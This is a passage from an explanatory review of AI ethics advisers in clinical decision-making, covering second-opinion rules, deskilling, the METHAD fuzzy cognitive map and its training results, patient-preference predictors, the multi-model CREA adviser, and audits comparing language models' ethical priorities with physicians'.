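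Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest another way optional advice can be useful, even when staff reject it. They want clinicians to use AI as an aid to decisions, never as a replacement for them. People often have strong moral intuitions without knowing where these come from. If a program displays the weights it gave to autonomy and beneficence, a committee that disagrees can see where it disagrees and has to explain why, for example, beneficence deserves more weight. The committee may then give the family a clearer explanation. In this process, people supply the reasons that Byrnes and Robinson complain are missing from a program's weights.

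The program does not have to give a verdict. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest that it could show which considerations lead to stopping treatment and which lead to continuing, so that people who disagree at least know why. In the ventilator case, it might show that giving priority to the directive leads to withdrawal, while giving priority to the later remark leads to a further trial. The physician and the nurse could then discuss what the patient meant, and the daughter can help with that.

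*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* describes a fuller version for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The system gives advice with a confidence level and explains why it did not recommend the doctor's preferred option. The doctor makes every decision but can rely on the system under pressure. The design depends on the advice and explanations being accurate, because otherwise doctors may drift towards wrong answers without noticing.

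### Second opinions

A hospital could also require a further step when a clinician disagrees with the program. Kempt and Nagel (2022) worked out such a rule for diagnosis in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*.

The argument starts with two physicians who disagree about a diagnosis. Because both are experts looking at the same evidence, each should become less confident. The physician in charge cannot simply dismiss the other's opinion, but the two can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree that they need more tests. A program cannot take part in this exchange. The physician could adjust its settings until it gave a sensible answer, but then it would no longer be a check on her. If she and the program disagree, she must either accept its diagnosis without being able to justify it or reject it without being able to rebut it.

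Kempt and Nagel compare the program to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it. The physician in charge should not just adopt the dead colleague's opinion, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. Under their "rule of disagreement", the physician makes her own diagnosis first. If the program's diagnosis matches hers, no further step is needed. If it conflicts with hers, another physician must give an opinion.

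Applied to ethical advice, the rule avoids both problems in Byrnes and Robinson's dilemma. Staff do not have to obey the program, but they cannot ignore it, because a disagreement brings in another person. The rule also weakens the objection about cost, since an ethicist would review only the disputed cases. Kempt and Nagel admit that their rule gives up part of the expected saving and assumes that experts are available. A rural hospital with no ethicist has the strongest motive to buy the software but nobody on site to settle a disagreement, though it could arrange a video consultation.

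However, the rule would not help the nurse as it stands. It triggers a review only when the program and the physician in charge disagree, and in the ventilator case both favor withdrawal. There would be no review, even though the nurse disagrees and has evidence that neither took into account. For ethical advice, the rule would have to let any member of the team, or the surrogate, call for the second human opinion.

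Agreement can also be misleading. In *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel, Jongsma and Sand argue that a physician bears the same burden of proof whether the program agrees or disagrees with her. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, cite work by Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false confirmation", in which the system endorses a clinician's mistaken first assessment. Rosenbacke and colleagues estimated that this affects 5 to 30 percent of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. Adding explanations did not meaningfully reduce it. The estimate does not concern ethical decisions, but the same thing could easily happen with them.

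This matters more for a program trained on human verdicts, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a physician is wrong in 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a program is wrong in 15. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong in about 3 cases and disagree in about 29, which a second person reviews. If the program has learned to make the same mistakes as the physician, they could both be wrong in as many as 15 cases and disagree in only 5. The hospital would see the program that shares the physician's mistakes as better because it agrees with the physician more often, but up to five times as many errors would go unreviewed.

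The order in which the clinician and the AI give their views matters too. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, worry that a physician might consult the machine first and fit her diagnosis to its output. They suggest a system that only reacts to a diagnosis she has already made. Developers could likewise build an ethics adviser that shows its recommendation only after the physician and the nurse have each written down a view.

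### Partners in reasoning

*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* (Salloch and Eriksen, 2024) describes a partnership in which patients and clinicians interpret the machine's output together, whereas people who call AI a partner in reasoning usually picture the machine as a colleague. The paper covers clinical decision support in general, including diagnostic tools.

Salloch and Eriksen object that laws and guidelines call for a "human in the loop" without saying what the human should do there. Much of the research compares how well physicians and machines perform, which doesn't answer that question. Salloch and Eriksen draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who reads Kant as treating people who reason together as "fellow workers", none of whom can dictate the conclusion. On this view, patients help judge what an output means, as well as supplying preferences for the physician to consider.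 Clinicians should be able to feed their judgments back to change the tool, rather than only receive its outputs.

Salloch and Eriksen also object to the usual metaphor of weighing principles against each other, because it gives no guidance on how to reason. They prefer to look for a decision that integrates the principles. The compromise of one more week on the ventilator would do this, because it reflects both the directive and the remark. A program that returns only "withdraw" or "continue" could not return that option.

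The patient on the ventilator can't reason with anyone, so her daughter and the nurse would have to take her place in the discussion. This is hard because they are reporting two different conversations with her, and each may have hopes of their own. Still, under this model, the decision stays with the people who knew the patient, and the program's output gives them something to discuss. How much it gives them depends on what the program shows, and a verdict alone leaves them very little to interpret.

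There are workable positions between obeying a program and ignoring it, but they all take staff time. A committee has to discuss the weights, a second person has to review the disagreement, or a nurse and a daughter have to sit down together. These approaches are much more useful to a hospital that wants better decisions and has the staff to make them than to one that hoped to manage without those staff.

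### What clinicians need in order to disagree

*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) argues that a physician's authority exists for the patient's benefit. Patients may refuse treatment for bad reasons or none, because it is their life, but physicians have no such freedom in their professional judgments. Physicians have discretion because general rules cannot cover every patient. If a tool served patients better, a hospital could justifiably limit that discretion. A physician's right to refuse on grounds of conscience is separate, and according to the paper, AI is unlikely to affect it.

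This is close to Raz's test for legitimate authority, and the paper concludes that existing tools fail it. Physicians therefore still need to be able to depart from a recommendation, which requires three things.

Physicians need information about the tool, including the quality of its training data and whether that data included patients like the one they are treating. The paper does not require physicians to understand how the tool produces every recommendation if it has proven benefits, but an AI ethics adviser has no record of proven benefits.

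Clinicians also need the competence to know what task the tool was built for, recognise a reasonable output, notice how using the tool affects their own abilities, and explain all this to a patient who may prefer a different option.

Finally, clinicians need the freedom to depart from AI recommendations when they have good reason. The paper found no proposals to require physicians to obey AI, but it warns that recommendations can become "quasi-commands" if physicians fear legal consequences for departing from them. Financial incentives can have a similar effect, as can short staffing that leaves no time for review. Rejecting a recommendation also takes more effort than accepting it, because the person who rejects it often has to produce more and better evidence than the recommendation was based on.

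AI advice could therefore become binding in practice without the hospital deciding that it should. Its policy might give staff the final say, while workload and fear of blame lead them to follow the program almost every time. *Redefining intelligence* notes that people who supervise algorithms in policing and criminal justice rarely exercise their own judgment, even when they can override the algorithms. It found little research on how this works in hospitals.

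Omeljančiuk and colleagues would make clinicians' freedom to deviate from AI recommendations a condition of using AI, and would ban forced automation. The clinician would still decide what should be done for a patient, even when AI helps establish what could be done. They also chose not to base their framework on principlism, partly because developers could code a list of principles into an algorithm that overrides the clinician's ethical judgment.

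This argument concerns physicians more than nurses. A nurse usually receives a physician's order, which may or may not reflect what the program recommended. She can depart from the program's recommendation only by challenging the physician, and a hospital's guarantee that physicians can override the program does not extend to her.

### Losing ethical skill

Even sound advice that staff are free to reject could do damage over time. If a program handles the hard cases for several years, nurses and physicians may become worse at handling them. Unlike deference, which affects the current decision, lost skill affects later ones, including those made when the program is unavailable or wrong. It also makes the right to override the program less useful, because staff no longer notice when they should use it.

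The best evidence for such a loss comes from a technical task. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. When experienced doctors worked without the tool, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4 percent of procedures before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall.

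No comparable study of ethical skill seems to exist, and the critics in Benzinger and colleagues' review who feared its loss offered only arguments. The colonoscopy result may not apply to ethics. Spotting polyps is a visual skill that these doctors use constantly, while ethical skill includes noticing that an ethical question has arisen, finding out what a frightened relative means, and arguing with a senior colleague. An AI ethics adviser takes over only the judgment about what to do and leaves the rest to staff, although a nurse who never has to build an argument may well get worse at it.

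Kempt and Nagel do not expect physicians to lose diagnostic skill under their rule, because physicians still have to make the first diagnosis. They consider over-reliance the more immediate danger, and compare it to drivers trusting an autopilot with tasks it was never certified to do. An AI ethics adviser that required staff to record their own view and reasons before showing its recommendation would give them the same practice in judging first, unless they typed a few words just to unlock the answer.

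Staff can also hand hard cases to a human ethicist. In the HIV case, though, the ethicist taught the team a distinction it could use again. To test whether clinicians learn as much from an AI program, researchers could give them new cases to reason through alone, before and after a year of using it. They would first have to agree on how to score the reasoning.

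## How systems built to give ethical advice reach a recommendation

A year-long trial of that kind would need a program that hospitals use, and hospitals don't use METHAD, the best-known ethics adviser. Its developers built it to find out whether a computer could reproduce the recommendations that ethics committees typically make. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD in enough detail to follow a case from the entry form to the final score, and to see where value judgments enter a transparent program.

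### A forerunner with one dilemma

METHAD's developers knew of one predecessor, MedEthEx, a prototype that Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described in 2006. It dealt with a single dilemma, whether staff should accept or challenge a patient's refusal of treatment that would help. The program extracted a general rule from a few solved cases. The rule was roughly that staff should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous (because of fear, for example) and accepting it would cause harm or forfeit a large benefit.

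The main attraction of the method is that a clinician can read that rule and argue with it. Meier and colleagues doubt that it would work for a wider range of cases. Explicit rules work well for true-or-false conditions but poorly for matters of degree, and so many factors interact in real cases that the full list of rules would be long and convoluted. A 2018 version of the forerunner added one more situation, reminding patients to take their medication, but the work never got past an early prototype and was not used in patient care.

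By contrast, deep neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, can handle vague information, but they need very large numbers of examples, and nobody can readily say what their internal parts stand for. Ethics cases are scarce because experts have to describe and label each one by hand. The developers chose a fuzzy cognitive map as a compromise, since it can learn from a few dozen cases and people decide in advance what each of its parts means.

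### Twenty fields

METHAD's users describe a case by filling in twenty fields. They begin with the patient's present health and likely course without the intervention, because an extra month of life may matter much more to some patients than to others. For beneficence, they enter how much the intervention could lengthen life or improve its quality, and how likely each gain is. They use a slider to record whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a better one. For non-maleficence, they enter the corresponding losses and their likelihood, along with the patient's willingness to risk them.

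Quality of life is hard to turn into a number. People who have never lived with a disability often underrate how good life is for those who have, so the developers let staff choose an established questionnaire that suits the patient and enter its score.

The autonomy fields cover the patient's age and decision-making capacity. Users can grade capacity in four steps instead of the usual yes or no. If capacity is impaired, an advance directive is considered next, with a rating for how well it fits the decision. A surrogate's view can also count, with a rating for how much the surrogate knows about the patient's wishes. If nobody knows what the patient wants, the recommendation is supposed to depend on benefit and harm alone.

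In the ventilator case, the physician would probably rate the directive as a close fit. The nurse heard the patient agree to try the ventilator for a while, so she would rate it lower. Much of their disagreement is about what to enter in that one field, and whoever fills in the form decides that before the program calculates anything.

On the form, the team also has to name an intervention to accept or reject. They could enter "one more week on the ventilator" instead of open-ended treatment, but someone would have to think of that compromise first.

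### From the form to a number

METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections. Some nodes hold facts about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult. Others hold broader ideas, such as autonomy, and one holds the recommendation. The calculation goes like this:

1. Each node adds up the values of the nodes that feed into it, after multiplying each value by the weight of its connection. Positive weights raise the total and negative weights lower it.
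2. An S-shaped function converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which keeps all the nodes on a comparable scale.
3. The node passes this number along its own connections.
4. The program repeats these steps until the values settle, and then reports the value of the output node. A 0 means strongly against the intervention and a 1 means strongly in favour.

An invented example with three inputs and a single pass shows what the weights do. Suppose the expected benefit is 0.3 with a weight of +2, the expected harm is 0.8 with a weight of −2, and the patient's wish for treatment is 0.2 with a weight of +3. The total is:

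(0.3 × 2) + (0.8 × −2) + (0.2 × 3) = 0.6 − 1.6 + 0.6 = −0.4

A common S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns −0.4 into 0.40. This is below the developers' cut-off of 0.5, so the program recommends against treatment. Changing the weight on harm from −2 to −1 raises the total to +0.4 and the output to 0.60, and the program then recommends treatment.

Both versions use the same prognosis and patient's wishes, and differ only in the weight they give to harm. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one weight to the other. A clinician who can read every number can see this value judgment, but still has to decide whether to accept it.

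The real network is harder to follow because values pass through it several times. For each case, METHAD can draw a graph of how the main nodes change from one round to the next. In one of the developers' examples, a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment. The graph spikes early because the medical benefit is very large, then falls as the patient's full capacity takes effect, and ends with a recommendation not to intervene. The graph only records how values spread through the network, though it can look like somebody changing their mind.

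A clinician could therefore inspect the inputs, the named nodes, the weights and the graph. Hildt thinks this lets users check whether a recommendation agrees with their own values. But she points out that METHAD's central concepts are poorly defined, and that people from different backgrounds may understand a term like "best interest" differently. Two clinicians could interpret the same score differently and not realize they disagree.

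### Where the weights come from

The developers set the weights using a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution, rather than by hand. The algorithm starts with many random sets of weights and tries each on cases that already have a solution. It combines the sets that come closest to those solutions to make a new generation, with an occasional random change to add variety. It stops when the results are good enough or no longer improve.

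Meier and colleagues considered three sources for the program's "correct" answers. They ruled out court judgments, because what is legal and what is ethical can differ, and public surveys, because short questions cannot capture the detail of a clinical case. They chose cases of the kind that ethics committees handle and took 69 from published collections. The source often suggested a preferred answer. Where it didn't, the team's ethicists predicted what a committee would most likely decide and entered that as the answer.

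The developers also added copies of cases with one fact changed, so that the program could learn how much that fact mattered. They then found a serious error. METHAD kept scoring treatment 0.3 to 0.6 too high when fully competent patients had refused something very beneficial. The textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. In many of the training cases, treatment with a large benefit and few side effects had been given, and the program had not learned that a refusal could outweigh that benefit. The developers reduced the error by adding more altered copies in which the patient's autonomy decided the outcome.

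They could do this because most ethicists agree that such a refusal should stand. If the program made a similar error in a case that divides ethicists, nobody would know which way to correct the weights, and perhaps nobody would notice the error.

### How often it agreed with the ethicists

To test METHAD, the developers trained it on two thirds of the cases and tried it on the rest. They did this with three different splits and trained ten versions on each, because the genetic algorithm involves chance. On the cases used in training, the program agreed with the textbooks and the team's ethicists 92 percent of the time. On new cases it agreed 75 percent of the time, where tossing a coin would have given 50. The results varied a great deal by type of case:

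| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in training | Agreement on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
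| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All cases | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The mental health result means little because it comes from three cases, and the other groups are small too. Still, METHAD did best on refusals, where the answer is often clear, and performed close to chance on futile treatment, where families and physicians often disagree.

Agreement is also a coarse measure. A score of 0.45 counts as wrong if the ethicists gave 0.6, but a score of 0.55 counts as right if they gave 1.0. On new cases, METHAD's scores differed from the ethicists' scores by 0.23 on average, slightly more than the difference between the scores behind the two opposite recommendations in the invented example above.

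METHAD's developers say it would need hundreds more cases to become robust. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues object that a program trained on committees' verdicts can at best match the committees, and more cases of the same kind would not answer that objection. They also see a possible advantage over people, because a program with broader training could take all the factors in a case into account at once. Someone reading a long, complicated case can attend to only part of it at a time, and may lean towards different judgments depending on which part.

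### Why METHAD leaves out justice

To include justice, the developers would have had to decide what counts as a fair distribution of medical resources, and no theory of fair distribution has general support. An egalitarian wants equal access to care, a utilitarian wants the greatest total benefit, and a libertarian gives priority to individual choice. Health systems differ along similar lines. Britain's National Health Service considers how many years of good-quality life a treatment adds, while the United States has traditionally left people to arrange much of their own protection. During the Covid-19 pandemic, countries published very different guidelines for allocating intensive care beds. Even people who shared a theory could calculate fairness differently.

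Users therefore have to account for cost and scarcity themselves. METHAD can't determine which of two patients should get the last bed. If another patient needs the ventilator, the team would have to weigh that patient's claim against a score of, say, 0.62, with no guidance on how much the claim should change the score. The developers reply that distributive justice matters little in most discussions of individual cases. That is probably true on an ordinary ward, but much less true in a full intensive care unit.

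### Objections and replies

*METHAD*, the project website of Meier, Hein and colleagues, lists 26 sets of authors who have commented on the project. Some seem to reject the whole idea, judging by the titles of their responses on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers. Barwise and Pickering titled theirs *The AI Needed for Ethical Decision Making Does Not Exist*, and Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou described a "technically sweet solution to a non-problem".

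In *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, Coin and Dubljević (2022), who work on a rival approach, raise three objections that a user could check.

Coin and Dubljević point out that many of the inputs are subjective, so the result depends on who enters them. In the invented example, a colleague who kept the original weights but rated the expected harm at 0.5 instead of 0.8 would get an output of 0.55, and the program would recommend treatment. They conclude that a single user should not set the values. A ward could have the physician and the nurse fill in the form separately and compare their answers, which might be more useful than the recommendation.

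Coin and Dubljević also object that METHAD has no neutral midpoint. If the considerations cancel out exactly, the output is 0.5, which the developers count as approval. Coin and Dubljević see this as a bias towards intervening. Exact ties must be rare, so this rule alone probably has little effect. The larger problem is that 0.51 and 0.49 produce opposite recommendations, although neither gives much support to either side. A middle band labelled "no recommendation" would represent such scores more accurately.

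Their most serious objection is that METHAD counts outcomes twice. It counts gains in length and quality of life under beneficence and losses in both under non-maleficence, and it leaves out fairness. Duties and rights therefore have less influence than they should. The early error about competent refusals fits this criticism, because the program gave a large medical benefit more weight than the patient's right to refuse.

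Coin and Dubljević's own model scores the person acting, the act and its consequences separately, and gives a zero to anything unknown. They assume that AI would at first make decisions only where all three scores support the same judgment. This is a sensible precaution for their main example, a rescue robot in a collapsed building, but it would do little for hospital staff, who want help when the considerations conflict.

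Later that year, in *Clinical Ethics*, the developers answered several commentaries (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they distinguish whether they built METHAD well from whether hospitals should use such a system at all. Their original paper already contains answers to some of the complaints about how METHAD was built. The system outputs a number instead of a yes or no, so that users can spot borderline cases and examine them more carefully. Developers can add, remove or change nodes to suit local law and culture. Meier and colleagues also want people to be able to override or appeal against any recommendation.

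METHAD's developers concede that its process will inevitably be more opaque than a well-run discussion among skilled ethicists. They also acknowledge that the program covers only decisions to start, continue or stop an intervention, which leaves out many of the questions people bring to ethicists, and that it may lack a field for something important. If the form had no place for a loss in quality of life, for instance, the program would learn to recommend a painful extra year to patients who would hate it.

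The developers did not use METHAD to advise on living patients, and Meier and Hein still called it a first feasibility study in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (2023). They suggest using such systems to train medical students, or to give patients and relatives informal guidance in cases that nobody considers important enough for an ethics committee. Teaching seems safer, because an instructor can show students how changing a weight changes the answer, while families would get informal guidance when no ethicist was looking at the case.

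### Predicting what the patient would choose

METHAD works best when someone knows what the patient wants. A preference predictor is meant for cases where the patient's wishes are uncertain, and the argument for it depends heavily on how often relatives guess those wishes wrong. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed studies that asked surrogates to predict a patient's choices in various scenarios, and found the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time.

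Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a population-based predictor of patients' treatment preferences in 2014. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want if they lost capacity, and look for links between their answers and characteristics such as age. Staff would then enter a patient's own characteristics and receive the probability that she would want a treatment. If the predictor used a simple statistical model, a clinician could check which characteristics affected the prediction and how similar people had answered.

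Suppose 80 of 100 people similar to the woman on the ventilator would refuse further treatment. That figure is useful if nothing else is known about her wishes, but her remark to the nurse is a reason to think she may be one of the other 20. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has compared the problem to "naked statistical evidence" in law. Many people would object to holding a man liable only because most people in his position had done something wrong, even if he probably had too.

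To address that worry, Brian Earp, one of Demaree-Cotton's co-authors, and other colleagues proposed a personalised predictor in 2024. Developers would further train a language model on material from the patient's own life, such as emails, social media posts and earlier treatment decisions. But a clinician could inspect much less of it, because its answer would depend on a very large number of internal settings that have no readable meaning. The model could produce reasons in the patient's own style, and her daughter might find them convincing even if her mother would never have given them.

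Researchers can test a predictor more directly than they can test METHAD. They can ask people who still have capacity what they would choose and count how often the program predicts their answers correctly, although people may choose differently once they are ill. If an accurate program gives a 70 percent chance that a patient would refuse treatment, stopping carries a 30 percent chance of ending her life against her wishes, and continuing carries a 70 percent chance of treating her against them. The team still has to make an ethical judgment about how much worse one mistake is than the other.

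Both the 2014 and the 2024 work are proposals. Neither reports using a predictor to make a decision about a patient.

### Five models and twenty steps

The newest design uses language models to deliberate in writing. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (Kim and Ahn, September 2026) describes this system, called CREA, which is a general moral adviser with no special medical knowledge. Its method comes partly from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people justify their moral views by adjusting particular judgments and general principles until they support each other.

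CREA follows a fixed procedure of up to twenty steps. It first produces an intuitive judgment about the dilemma and compares it with relevant principles. If they agree, the system skips the search for alternatives and goes to a final review. If they conflict, it generates other options, writes counterarguments, and scores the considerations for and against each candidate. The system adopts a candidate if the points in its favour exceed the points against it by at least 30. Otherwise, it goes through another round of adjustment before the review.

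The fuller versions use five commercial language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. At five of the steps, one model drafts a response, the others write their own, and the first combines them and notes which model contributed what. The largest version can also look up philosophical sources and the system's own earlier cases.

Kim and Ahn ran four versions on twenty dilemmas, 500 times each. Dividing the work among specialised agents that all used the same model did not improve how well the advice was justified, but adding the other models did. The average justification score on a five-point scale was 4.63 for the simplest version, 4.66 with separate agents, 4.79 with five models and 4.83 with the extra sources.

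These differences are small, and the same five models that wrote the advice also graded it. Kim and Ahn consider this the most serious limit on interpreting the scores, since models trained on overlapping texts may share the same biases. The version with extra sources also had an advantage because it could look up its own earlier answers to the same dilemma. People have judged only an earlier single-model version of the procedure. Five experts, one of them from medicine, rated 25 of its runs and gave the final judgments an average of 3.85 out of 5.

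A clinician could inspect far more of CREA's output than of METHAD's. Its written record shows where the first judgment conflicted with a principle, which objections came up, and how many points each side received. The nurse could find the step that relied on the directive and dispute it in ordinary language. Audits of language models have examined whether such written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

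The record also contains value judgments of the same kind as METHAD's weights. Kim and Ahn chose the 30-point margin during pilot runs and acknowledge that it has no independent ethical justification. The early exit could matter even more on a ward. If the first option the system generated for the woman on the ventilator were to follow her directive, the principle of respect for autonomy would seem to support it, and the procedure could end without considering any alternative.

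Kim and Ahn did not test CREA with patients or measure its effect on anyone's decisions. They do not know whether it would help users notice what they had overlooked or make them more likely to defer to it.

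## Audits of what language models recommend in medical dilemmas

Staff can skip CREA's twenty steps and type a case into a general language model instead. Unlike METHAD, such a model has no list of value weights that a clinician can read, so auditors have to give it many dilemmas and infer its priorities from what it recommends. They can also check whether it repeats its answers, and whether other models and people agree with it. None of this shows that the advice is right, since a model can consistently give bad advice.

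### Fifty dilemmas, twelve models and twenty-five physicians

The most detailed audit so far is *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, which introduces a method called VALUEPRISM. It uses 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. Her parents want all treatment to continue, while several clinicians think the procedures and sedation have become disproportionate. The options are to place a new central line and continue intensive care, or to remove the breathing tube and give comfort care. The case rules out a time-limited trial as a compromise.

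GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from published ones, and physicians reviewed 110 of the drafts. They rejected 60, often because the answer depended on medical evidence or because the patient's or surrogate's authority already settled it. Two physicians reviewed each remaining case, the second without seeing the first's assessment.

In January 2026, VALUEPRISM's developers gave each of twelve models every case ten times and told them to answer as an experienced physician and pick one option. Twenty-five physicians in the United States answered each case once.

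The physicians disagreed widely. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70 percent of their votes. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.244, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Individual models were mostly consistent across runs, with a typical model giving the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of the cases. The prompt's requirement to choose did not fully explain this, since about 99 percent of responses still recommended one of the two options when the developers dropped that requirement.

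The developers found no sign that models vary their answers more on the cases that divide physicians. The correlation between a model's variability and the physicians' disagreement averaged −0.005 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across the models. A nurse who asks the same model five times and gets "withdraw" each time has therefore learned almost nothing about whether physicians would agree with one another.

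Ten answers from one model are more like ten answers from one physician than like answers from ten physicians. The audit shows that repeating a question to one model is no substitute for asking several people. It doesn't show that models are more rigid than individual physicians, because each physician answered only once and nobody knows how often they would have changed their answers.

### Working back from choices to values

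VALUEPRISM's cases carry labels that the models and physicians never saw. For each option, a label says whether it promotes a principle (+1), violates it (−1) or leaves it unaffected (0). Subtracting the second option's score from the first's gives a difference between −2 and +2 for each of the four principles. The method then finds the four weights that best predict a decision-maker's choices across all 50 cases, using this formula:

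log-odds of choosing option 1 = (autonomy weight × autonomy difference) + (beneficence weight × beneficence difference) + (non-maleficence weight × non-maleficence difference) + (justice weight × justice difference)

The log-odds of an option are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing it to the chance of not choosing it. Zero means an even chance, and a positive number means the option is more likely than not to be chosen.

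In an invented case, a psychiatrist has to decide whether to hold a suicidal patient in hospital against his will or let him go home as he asks. The hold violates his autonomy and discharge promotes it, so the autonomy difference is −2. The hold promotes beneficence and non-maleficence while discharge leaves both unaffected, so each of those differences is +1. Neither option affects justice. With weights of 0.8 for autonomy, 0.5 for beneficence and 0.3 for non-maleficence, the log-odds of choosing the hold are:

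(0.8 × −2) + (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 1) = −1.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.8

The S-shaped function from the METHAD example turns −0.8 into a 31 percent chance of a recommendation to hold the patient. If the autonomy weight is 0.3 instead, the total is −0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = +0.2, and the chance rises to 55 percent. Holding him is now the more likely recommendation, although the patient and the risk have not changed.

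These percentages describe a tendency across cases with the same pattern of differences. A model with a 31 percent chance of recommending the hold might do so in 31 of 100 such cases, yet give the same answer every time it is asked about a particular case.

The formula uses the same weight for a principle in every case, so it cannot detect a distinction like the one the ethicist drew in the HIV case between a single dose and lifelong treatment.

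### How the models compared with the physicians

To compare decision-makers, VALUEPRISM converts the weights into shares that add up to 100 percent, called a value profile. The conversion enlarges differences. For example, the first set of weights in the invented case, with a justice weight of 0, would become shares of about 66, 21, 10 and 3 percent. A small share therefore doesn't mean that a model ignores a principle.

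| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

The developers then measured how far each model's profile was from the physicians' pooled profile. Eight of the original twelve models fell within the distance that separated 95 percent of individual physicians from their colleagues. The other four were GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which gave autonomy between 6.1 and 12.8 percent.

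Most models fell within the physicians' range, but statistical noise made that range wider and so easier to fall within, because each physician's profile rests on only 50 single answers. When the developers used a method that pulls uncertain profiles towards the average, the physicians' range narrowed, and eight of the twelve models then had a probability above 85 percent of lying outside it.

All twelve models gave autonomy a smaller share than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it a smaller share than any of the 25 physicians did. The overall distance does not show this pattern. If the pattern holds in clinical practice, a physician who asks one of these models about a patient's refusal may get advice that gives the refusal less weight than her colleagues would.

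However, the profiles depend on the labels, which physicians often disagree about. When eight physicians relabelled the cases, pairs of them agreed on only 59 percent of labels on average. With the new labels, half the models had a different top principle, and only two kept the same order for all four principles. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians changed much less. The finding that GPT-5.2 differed from this panel is therefore more reliable than the finding that avoiding harm is Claude Opus 4.5's top principle.

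The panel itself consisted of unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and included no nurses. OpenAI partly funded the work.

Newer versions have since replaced the GPT, Claude and Gemini models in the January test. In July 2026 the developers repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose profile moved just inside the physicians' range. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases, so a hospital that had checked the older model could find that an update had changed some of its advice.

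### Sixty short cases

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, tested whether different models give the same advice. They wrote 60 dilemmas and put each one three times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Each model had to answer yes or no to a proposed action and give a reason. All but the Llama model are recent enough to resemble what staff might have used in 2025, though their makers have since released newer ones.

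DeepSeek-R1 had the highest share of yes answers, at 44.4 percent, followed by Claude at 42.4 percent and GPT-5 and Gemini at 38.9 percent each. The Llama model's share was only 16.7 percent. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only statistically significant differences were between Llama and the others.

On average, any two models gave the same answer 79 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. This is higher than the physicians' kappa in VALUEPRISM, but the two figures can't be compared directly because they come from different cases. Much of the disagreement came from the Llama model. The five models disagreed in 27 of the 59 cases that all of them answered, and Llama was the only one to differ in 13 of those. The four larger models disagreed among themselves in the other 14, about a quarter of the 59.

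These models also gave confidence scores, which were a poor guide to whether a model would repeat its answer. Claude had the lowest median score, 0.75 out of 1, but its answers never changed across the three runs. Gemini had the highest, 0.95, and its answer changed in six cases. A high confidence score for a recommendation to withdraw treatment should not persuade the nurse to drop her objection.

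The audit is a limited guide to bedside advice. Only 20 of the cases concern clinical practice, and half the scenarios are 18 words or shorter. The ventilator case would lose most of its difficulty at that length, because the directive would barely fit, let alone what the patient told the nurse. No clinical ethicist helped write the cases. Mitsuyama and colleagues measured agreement, without setting correct answers or claiming that the majority was right.

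### Who should get the kidney

Two studies compared models with people on the allocation of a scarce organ. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2025, had models choose between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. It compared their answers with those of people who had faced the same choices in earlier experiments. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded.

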